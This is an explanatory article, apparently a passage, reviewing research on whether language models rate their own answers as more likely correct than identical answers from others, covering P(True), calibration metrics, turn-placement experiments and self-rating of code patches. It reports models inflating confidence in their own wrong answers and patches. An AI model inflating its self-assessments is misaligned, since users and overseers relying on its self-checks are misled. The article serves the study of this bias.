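# Language models' bias toward their own answers when they evaluate themselves

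## How a language model is asked to judge its own answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies turn these models into chatbots by training them further on conversations and people's ratings of replies. Chatbots answer factual questions fluently but sometimes wrongly, and a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, so users and engineers ask the model how sure it is. Self-evaluation is a model's judgment of whether its own answer is correct. When that judgment is good, software can use it, for instance to send doubtful answers to a person or a stronger model. When a model rates an answer higher merely because the answer is its own, wrong answers get through the check.

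Suppose a user asks a language model "Who was the third president of the United States?", the model answers "James Monroe", and the user then types "Is that correct?" The third president was Thomas Jefferson; Monroe was the fifth. The question and the wrong answer come from the prompts in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study by researchers at Anthropic (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022).

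To reply, the model takes in the whole conversation as text, including its own answer, and computes the next token from that. It has no separate record of how it arrived at "James Monroe", so if "Thomas Jefferson" was a close runner-up, the model has to work that out again from the text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that by default the service keeps no conversation history between requests, so the developer sends the full history each time. A newer option lets the service store the conversation instead, but the model still works from the text.

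### User turns and assistant turns

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, in which a chat template marks who wrote each part. Hugging Face is a company that distributes open models and the software to run them. Its *Chat templates* explains that the developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and the template converts the list into one sequence with special marker tokens between the parts. The user turn is the part marked as written by the person, and the assistant turn is the part marked as written by the model. Formats differ even between chat models built on the same base model. One such model has markers that open and close each user instruction, while another has a marker with the speaker's role at the start of every message. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. Without it, the model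 may continue the user's message.

These markers record a role, which may not match who wrote the text. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant turns themselves instead of using Claude's. On some models, they can also write the first words of a reply and let the model finish it. A researcher can therefore put "James Monroe" into the assistant turn of a model that would have answered "Thomas Jefferson", or move an answer the model gave into the user turn. Much of the evidence on self-evaluation depends on being able to make such changes.

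### P(True)

"Is that correct?" invites a paragraph in reply, and a paragraph is hard to score. Kadavath and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that yields a number:

1. Give the model the question and let it produce an answer.
2. Start a new prompt with the same question, followed by the label "Proposed Answer" and the answer from step 1.
3. Ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and end the prompt just where the letter should come.
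4. Read off the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

That probability is P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. If the proposed answer is James Monroe and the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.7, its P(True) is 0.7, which is far too high for a false answer. The model doesn't have to write anything in step 4, because the researchers read the probabilities directly.

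The probability a model gives that its own answer is correct depends on the prompt. The 2022 models' values were poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no solved examples, but much better with twenty. Showing a model several of its own attempts at the question also helped. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) adapted the procedure for models whose developers did not release token probabilities. They asked the true-or-false question repeatedly and used the share of "True" replies as an estimate.

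A language model is asked whether its answer is true or false because that question is about the claim, while the probability of the answer itself is the probability of a particular string of words. "Washington" and "George Washington" make the same claim and split the probability between them, and a long claim has so many paraphrases that each one looks unlikely. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) distinguishes this uncertainty over wordings from uncertainty over claims.

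### Stated confidence

The other common method is to have the model write its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase such as "very high". This stated confidence can be collected without access to the model's probabilities, and it is the kind that ordinary users see.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. For each type of problem, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that rate as the confidence it should learn to state. These labels were rough, since even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low one because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications. Even so, the trained model's stated confidence remained moderately accurate on unfamiliar types of problem. A year later, Tian and colleagues showed that chatbots such as ChatGPT could give usable confidence estimates when asked, with no special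 training.

Researchers word the request in many ways:

- Tian and colleagues compared one reply containing both answer and probability with a two-stage version, in which the model answers first and gives the probability in a second round of dialogue.
- Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked for a percentage, and separately for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.
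- The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of ten percentage points. It shows the answer under the heading "Your previous answer".

That last heading explicitly labels the answer as the model's own, regardless of the turn markers, so an experiment on authorship has to account for the wording of the request as well as the position of the answer.

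A model's stated confidence and its P(True) can disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that stated confidence depends on both how well a model can estimate its own uncertainty and how accurately it can put that uncertainty into words. A bias that appears in both measures is therefore better evidence that the model favors its own answers than a bias in only one.

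### P(IK), and judgments made before answering

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models to produce it. For each question they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1, a setting that picks each token with the probability the model gives it, and marked each answer right or wrong. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label from the question, so P(IK) estimates how often the model's own answers to that question would be right.

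In one of their examples, their largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The forecast rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had never trained the model on questions with articles attached. They credit Owain Evans with the observation that a model can appear to "know" an answer by guessing. If it is asked for a composite number and names a whole number up to 100 at random, it will be right about three times in four, so it will appear to "know" one with probability 0.75.

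P(IK) and P(True) answer different questions, and Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the difference out. Let *x* be the question, *z* the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, *ŷ* the answer, and *c* a variable that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

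After answering, a model judges the one answer it gave rather than all the answers it might have given. Suppose that a model correctly names Jefferson in 27 of 30 attempts. Before it answers, its confidence should be 90%. If it then writes "James Monroe", its confidence should fall to nearly zero.

Whether a model judges before or after it answers also matters for studying bias, because a preference for its own answer can distort only a judgment made afterward. A judgment made beforehand can be wrong for other reasons. For example, a question full of well-known names may look easier than it is.

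### Measuring whether confidence is right

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it rates at 80% are right 80% of the time. If a model rates ten answers at 90% and six are right, its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 percentage points below its confidence.

Real models give many different ratings, and the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap in each bin and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

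$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. In the example, all ten answers are in one bin, and the ECE is 0.30.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence *p* and the outcome *c*:

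$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Each of the six right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average score is 0.33. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is rated above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the ratings, not their size. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

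The three measures can pull apart sharply, as three ways of rating the same ten answers show:

| Ratings for six right and four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the right answers, 85% for the wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

The model in the middle row has a perfect ECE, even though its confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The scores of the model in the bottom row separate the two without a mistake, but its ECE of 0.37 is the worst of the three. That value also depends on using bins ten points wide, and would be 0.31 if all ten answers were in one bin.

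The choice of metric affects whether a study detects a model's bias toward its own answers. If a model adds the same amount to every rating of its own work, its AUROC does not change, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note of inflated confidence in general. The inflation does show up in the ECE, the average rating, and usually the Brier score, so a study that reports only AUROC could miss the bias completely. ECE figures from different studies are also hard to compare because the studies calculate them differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into each bin and, on multiple-choice questions, counted only the model's top choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used bins of equal width and counted the confidence in all four options.

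*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions, asking for each answer together with a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875 on the Brier measure, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the guessing baseline, and the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Capable models can apparently state sensible confidence, but this can't be assumed of any given model, and developers rarely publish the figures needed to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration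 figures in any of them.

### Measuring whether text is familiar

Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model; low perplexity means the model finds it predictable. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)^{-1/T}$$

where each factor is the probability that the model gives to a token after seeing everything before it. Treat each name in the running example as one token. Suppose that the model gives "James" a probability of 0.1 and then gives "Monroe" 0.4. The product is 0.04, and the perplexity is 1/√0.04 = 5, as if the model had chosen among five equally likely tokens at each step. If "Thomas" gets 0.8 and "Jefferson" after it 0.8, the perplexity is 1/√0.64 = 1.25.

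A model writes by picking tokens that it finds probable, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. Low perplexity is weak evidence of truth. Kadavath and colleagues measured their models' average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on their own answers to trivia questions and found that, more often than not, it was lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones. A model that judged an answer by its familiarity would therefore be using relevant evidence, but that evidence would mislead it whenever it found a false answer probable.

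### The 2022 warning and its footnote

Kadavath and colleagues were optimistic overall. When their largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But they warned that judging its own answers may be harder for a model than judging answers written by people. Its own answers may lie close to the border between what it accepts and rejects, or it "may simply be overconfident about its own samples".

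Their evidence does not distinguish between the two. They found that judges of every size could more easily sort answers into right and wrong when the answers came from smaller models. This was true even of the smallest model, so its own answers were the easiest for it to sort. The difficulty seems to have depended more on the quality of the model that wrote the answers than on which model judged them. They also measured sorting by AUROC, which cannot reveal whether a judge inflates all its ratings equally.

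Language models usually have no explicit way to tell whether they wrote a given piece of text or a third party supplied it, according to a footnote in the paper. The main experiments used models without chat training, and the prompt labeled the answer only "Proposed Answer", with no indication of who wrote it. If those models did favor their own answers, they could only have been responding to something in the text.

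The same footnote cites an argument that this ignorance is dangerous in itself. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is still one half. A model that cannot tell its own guesses from outside data will mistake the guesses for evidence about the world and become convinced that they are right.

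Chat templates now mark the difference described as missing in the footnote. When "James Monroe" appears in the assistant turn, the markers around it identify the answer as the model's own. By Ortega and colleagues' reasoning, this should help, since a model that recognizes a guess as its own can avoid counting it as evidence. But the label could also lead to the opposite error, in which the model trusts the answer because it is marked as its own.

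### Three sources of a high rating

If a chatbot rates its own answer at 90%, the rating may be accurate, since models answer many questions correctly. A model that prefers its own text to someone else's is also not biased if its text is better. To distinguish bias from accurate judgment, researchers need to know which answers are right.

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are familiar, meaning that it finds their text predictable. If so, it should rate an equally predictable answer from another writer just as highly.

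A model may rate an answer higher because it treats the answer as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the term "ownership bias" for a model having more confidence in an answer when it is placed in the assistant turn, as if the model had written it, than when the identical answer is placed in the user turn.

Authorship, correctness and familiarity are hard to separate. Correct answers tend to be more predictable, so a model that prefers familiar text can appear to have good judgment. Moving an answer from one turn to the other doesn't change its wording or its truth, but it changes the tokens that come before it and so changes its perplexity. Even the cleanest comparison of authorship may therefore include some difference in familiarity.

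## The same answer presented as the model's own or as someone else's

Researchers can rule out differences in quality and style by keeping an answer fixed and changing only its apparent author, for instance by moving "James Monroe" from the user turn to the assistant turn. If a model rates the answer at 70% in one turn and 50% in the other, the 20-point difference must come from the turn markers, the wording of the request, or the effect of either on how predictable the answer is.

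### Six open models and GPT-5.2

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made this comparison with six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects.

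In the assistant-turn version, the user asks a question and lists the options, the assistant turn contains a letter such as "B", and a second user message asks how confident the model is. In the user-turn version, a single user message contains the question, the options, the letter and the request. The researchers collected P(True), a percentage and a confidence phrase. They repeated each request with every option as the answer, so the models rated A, B, C and D in both versions.

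All six models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant turn. The average differences, in percentage points, were:

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
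| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Every difference is statistically significant, but the sizes vary widely. The confidence Llama 3.1 70B stated as percentages hardly changed, while the confidence Qwen3 30B expressed in phrases rose by 46 points. Larger models in a family did not reliably show smaller gaps. The gap appears in P(True) as well as in stated confidence, so it can't come only from how models put confidence into words. GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, also showed the gap, with differences of 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases.

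Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found the gap on questions without listed options. Depending on the method, it averaged 7.5 to 19.6 points on an open-ended version of MMLU, 10.1 to 19.5 on GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and 8.0 to 10.9 on TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions).

Some of the larger models hardly showed the bias on GSM8K. Qwen3 30B's stated confidence rose by about one point whether it gave a percentage or a phrase, and Gemma 3 27B's rose by 1.6 points for percentages and 3.1 for phrases. A model that can easily redo the arithmetic may rely less on being told who gave the answer. Size alone doesn't explain these small increases, however, because Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) on the same benchmark rose by 36.6 points, the largest P(True) gap in any of the tests.

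### Moving the answer to the user turn

These results suggest a cheap remedy. After a model answers, the software copies the answer into a user message and asks for confidence there. Nobody has to retrain the model. On MMLU, the six models' average scores improved on both measures of error, where lower is better:

| Method | ECE, assistant turn | ECE, user turn | Brier, assistant turn | Brier, user turn |
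|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

For phrases, the user-turn ratings were better calibrated than those of the base models, which have had no chat training (average ECE 0.340). For P(True) and percentages, they were still worse than the base models' ratings (0.096 and 0.393).

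Much of chat models' overconfidence has other causes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, without asking the model to judge anything. Chat training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and adding the chat template raised it by another 2.7. Moving the answer to the user turn does not remove the effects of that training.

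### Three wrong options out of four

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged 198% to 315% with the answer in the assistant turn and 135% to 243% with it in the user turn. These totals are the average ratings multiplied by four (a gap of 15.8 points per option becomes 63 points in the total), so they are not separate evidence of ownership bias. Even with the remedy of moving the answer to the user turn, models were still overconfident, with an average rating of 34% to 61% when it should be 25%.

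Inserting every option also makes the improvement in ECE easy to achieve. If confidence is above accuracy in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula have no effect, and

$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

The design fixes accuracy at 25%, so lowering the average confidence by one point also lowers the ECE by one point, whether or not the model has become any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence followed this pattern closely. When expressed as a percentage, it fell by 18.1 points and its ECE by 17.9; when expressed as a phrase, it fell by 26.8 points and its ECE by 26.1.

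The Brier score is a harder test because no constant rating can beat the guessing baseline of 0.1875. The user-turn averages for P(True) and percentages are worse than this baseline, and the average for phrases is only slightly better. The exceptions are the two Qwen3 models with phrases, which scored 0.060 and 0.064 in the user turn, against 0.476 and 0.492 in the assistant turn. Lowering every rating by the same amount could not have produced this improvement, so in those two cases moving the answer to the user turn helped the models separate right answers from wrong ones.

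AUROC would have settled the question for the other models, but the paper doesn't report it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted the individual ratings, and the shift was clearest among wrong answers rated near zero in the user turn. Some of these were rated as high as 60% in the assistant turn.

In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it chose, and the chat models chose correctly on 58% to 83% of MMLU questions. The same cut in confidence could then go too far. If a model is right 80% of the time and rates its answers at 90% on average, lowering its ratings by 27 points would take them from 10 points too high to 17 points too low. The open-ended tests ease this concern somewhat, because each prompt contained only one answer, which the paper describes as self-generated, and calibration was also better in the user turn. Average ECE was lower there by 6.3 to 18.1 points on MMLU and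 by 8.0 to 14.2 on GSM8K.

A model does not always review its own work better in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had a model look for them. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, while a single review in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

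### Planted answers and different wording

For each MMLU question, three of the four answers placed in the model's turn as its "own" were ones it would not have chosen, so the averages mostly reflect such answers. This matters for the researchers' self-consistency explanation, which is that the model trusts the answer because it assumes it would have answered differently if it had not been confident.

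That assumption is reasonable when the model really chose the answer. Suppose a model picks the right option 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. It then picks any particular wrong option less than 7% of the time, so learning that it picked "B" multiplies the odds on "B" by twelve. If "B" had seemed 25% likely, it becomes 80% likely. But the inference fails when a researcher planted the "B", because the model didn't choose it. Even when the model did choose it, a model that reasons this way counts its own guess as new evidence, like the model with the two boxes.

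The prompts in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' appendix also differ in wording, although they describe the place of the answer as the only difference. When the model is asked to state its confidence that the answer is correct as a percentage or a phrase, the assistant-turn request refers to "your answer" and the user-turn request to "the answer". The assistant-turn prompt also opens with an instruction to answer the question, while the user-turn prompt opens by announcing a question "(with answer)". The gaps in stated confidence therefore combine the effect of the turn markers with the effect of the word "your", which tells the model whose answer it is.

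### The contrast with sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to go along with what the user says, even when the user is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews earlier research in which Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with model size and with training on human feedback, and Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to people's preference for replies that agree with them. A sycophantic model should be more confident in an answer when it is presented as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were less confident in such answers, and concluded that ownership affects a model's confidence estimates more than sycophancy does.

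Their prompts are a weak test of that. The user never claims to believe the answer, so the model has no opinion to agree with. A fairer test would have the user write "I think it was James Monroe". Even then, the name itself might influence the model more than the user's opinion. *Not One Belief* separated the stance a user takes from the answer the user gives, and found that for short factual answers, the answer accounted for almost all of the effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the similar possibility that a wrong claim sways a model no matter who makes it.

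Models often abandon their own answers when they see a competing one. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same model debate. Each copy answered a question, saw its own answer and another copy's, labeled by source, and then answered again. When the two answers differed, the researchers counted how often the model switched to the other copy's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). Conformity was usually higher across four models and three benchmarks, though Mistral 7B was more obstinate on GSM8K.

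A model might switch because it already half believed its peer's answer. To separate that from the effect of the labels, Choi and colleagues described the gap as

$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(a_{\text{peer}} - a_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}.$$

Here *a* is the strength of the model's existing belief in each answer, *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of who gave it, and *A* is the total weight over all possible answers. Because the debaters are copies of one model, the belief terms cancel on average. Removing the labels should make the two values of *w* equal and reduce the gap to zero. For Qwen2.5 32B on MMLU, the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024, so nearly all of that model's deference came from knowing which answer was its peer's.

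This is compatible with ownership bias, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model one answer at a time, while Choi and colleagues showed it two conflicting answers. A model can rate an answer too highly when it sees that answer alone and still drop it as soon as it sees a different one.

### Code patches

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Models wrote patches (sets of changes to a program) for problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, with automatic tests that establish whether a patch works. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible.

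The models then rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- The patch is in the user turn of a fresh conversation, introduced as "a proposed code patch".
- The model writes the patch and rates it in the same reply.
- The patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate "the above patch".

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later reply, and 0.89 in the same reply as the patches. Counting each tie as half an error, GPT-5 misordered about 1% of pairs in a fresh conversation and 11% in the same reply.

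Unlike the multiple-choice experiment, this one provides evidence about ranking. AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. The effect also doesn't depend on the word "your", because the request was to rate "the above patch". However, the paper gives no margins of error for these AUROC figures, and the starting value of 0.99 left almost no room for an increase.

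Khullar and colleagues argue that the effect is strongest when the model really wrote the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same arrangements, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. But that comparison changes the rater as well as the author, and Claude Sonnet 4 might be less prone to the bias. A test in which the models rated their own and one another's patches is better evidence. Ratings rose mainly when the rater and the author were the same model.

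Khullar and colleagues found weaker effects on ordinary questions. In the multiple-choice test, a model rated every option, chose one, and then rated them all again. The test used 1,200 MMLU questions in mathematics and science and 1,000 invented questions that have no answer, so knowledge could not help with them. The researchers compared how much the rating rose for the chosen option and for options they filled in themselves, to separate a model's preference for its own choice from the effect of seeing any option filled in. Models gave extra weight to the option they had selected. On open-ended questions, the bias was modest and some models did not show it. The researchers say they expected a weaker effect on questions because those tests did not use answers the model had just generated.

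Two of their other findings come from ratings of how harmful a patch was, so they apply to correctness only by analogy. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated a patch did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch, or that another model had, made little difference. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale.

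### Labels that state the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that stated authorship shifted ratings. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. Because the models wrote no text, writing style could not show which model had made a selection.

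The same ten models then rated the selections for originality, coherence and two other qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Without labels, they had no consistent preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and how harshly each judge rated. For the main test, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had rated almost equally. The judge then rated each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model".

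Judges rated selections 0.43 points higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection changed the rating by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the label had the same effect on a judge's own selections as on those by other models. All ten judges rated selections higher under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings without a label, six judges both raised selections labeled as their own and lowered those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the selections labeled as its own and left the others about the same, while GPT-5.5 lowered the selections labeled as another model's and left those labeled as its own unchanged.

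Selecting a story has no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether the labels made the judges less accurate. A follow-up came a little closer to questions of fact by having the models judge 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten to even out their style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24. Feasibility and expected effectiveness come closest to predicting whether a proposal will work, and the label lowered the first by 0.12 and had no significant effect on the second.

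Other tests of labels have found small or inconsistent effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to grade writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the name of the file, for instance to "Document_from_Claude.md". On four texts that Popov had written, filenames with the model's own brand scored lower than those with rival brands by 0.04 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but higher by 0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon. On texts written by the judge's own family of models, the own-brand filename raised scores by 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, with no reliable effect for Claude.

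The effect behind these averages varied widely between texts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one of Popov's own texts 0.75 points higher when the filename attributed it to Claude than when it named a rival, but scored another text 0.56 points lower. The model also has to connect the name in a filename with itself, which it doesn't have to do when the wording is "your own selection".

Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the bias was below 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter article, describes a test on 25 pieces of Python code labeled with randomly assigned authors. Claude gave about the same grades to code attributed to itself as to code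 attributed to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

### Whether the model must have written the answer

The studies disagree about whether real authorship matters:

| Study | What the model rated | How the prompt indicated the author | Did real authorship matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | One of four options | Turn markers, plus "your answer" for stated confidence | Large gaps even with planted answers |
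| Khullar and colleagues | A code patch | Turn markers | Yes, the effect was mostly on the model's own patches |
| Chae and colleagues | Twenty story elements | A sentence in the prompt | No |

The length of the answer may explain part of this. Only the turn marker indicates who chose a letter such as "B". A patch can run to many lines, and another model's code may be unexpected enough to be evidence that the marker is wrong. The story selections fall in between. A simple program could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, but the judges showed no sign of using that information. If this explanation is right, a planted patch should produce the full bias as long as the rater finds it as predictable as its own code, but none of these studies tested this.

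Averaging may explain another part of the gap. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues averaged the results for the option a model would have chosen with those for the three it would have rejected. Rejected options start with low ratings and have more room to rise, so they could account for much of the average gap. Reporting the gap separately for the chosen option would show whether choosing an answer increases it. In the multiple-choice test by Khullar and colleagues, ratings rose more for the option a model had selected than for the ones the researchers filled in, which suggests that choosing does have an effect.

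Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answer's position constant and varied its origin. They placed an answer in the assistant turn after the word "Guess:" and had the model write only a probability, without telling it who had supplied the answer. Models gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. They were about as confident in their own errors as in the correct answers.

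The two wrong answers are worded differently here, so the comparison does not attribute the same text to two sources. Kim and Kang point out that the model may favor its own error because it still judges it correct, without recognizing it as its own. The five models in their main test had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Still, 4.4 points is small compared with the average gaps of 16 to 27 points that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got by moving an answer between turns. For short answers, the text's position in the conversation seems to matter more than its source.

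### Whether a label is enough

Khullar and colleagues concluded that stating the author has little effect, while Chae and colleagues found a clear one, but the effects they measured were similar in size. Chae and colleagues found a difference of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which is about 7% of the range. Khullar and colleagues treated half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% of the range, as little change. They were comparing the effect of labels with the much larger shifts that came from rating a patch in the conversation that produced it, and a difference of a few percent seems small next to those.

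Most of the gap that Chae and colleagues measured also comes from judges marking other models down. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points compared with no label, and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28. A judge that reads "another language model" learns that the author is a machine as well as someone else. In Popov's second experiment, all three judges gave texts lower scores when the filename named an AI model than when it named a person, and in the test on Python code Claude preferred code that it believed a human had written. Some of the supposed ownership effect may therefore be a penalty for AI authorship. A third label attributing the selection to a person would have helped to separate the two effects.

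The effect of a hint about authorship probably also depends on what the model is judging. A list of story elements contains nothing that settles whether it deserves a 4 or a 5, so a hint about the author can change the rating. Code contains evidence that a capable model can check, but some cues about authorship can still affect its judgment. GPT-5, for example, misjudged its own patches in the conversation where it wrote them.

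Labeling an answer as the model's own in a fresh conversation also gives the model a different cue from placing the answer in its own earlier turn. The label is a claim that the model wrote the answer in the past, whereas chat training has taught the model to continue consistently from the text in its own turns. This could explain why position affects judgments of correctness more than a label does.

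The experiments so far don't completely isolate the effect of position, because the phrase "your answer" in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' prompts also labels the answer as the model's own. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test all four combinations, with the answer in either turn and the request referring to it as "your answer" or "the answer". One experiment in the next section changes the label instead, by attributing a model's earlier answer to a different model.

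## What changes when a model can see its earlier answer

When a chatbot is asked to check its answer, it can see that answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured the effect of this by showing models their earlier answers in some trials and hiding them in others. Whether the effect is a mistake depends on how much weight a model should give its earlier answer.

### How much an earlier answer should count

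Suppose a question offers two options, Jefferson and Monroe, and a judge gives Jefferson 60%. The judge then learns that a source that is right 75% of the time also answered "Jefferson". If the source's errors are unrelated to the judge's, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82,$$

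so confidence should rise from 60% to about 82%.

Now suppose the source had only read the same encyclopedia article as the judge. It would then have answered "Jefferson" whoever the third president really was. Its answer repeats evidence the judge has already counted, so the judge's confidence should stay at 60%.

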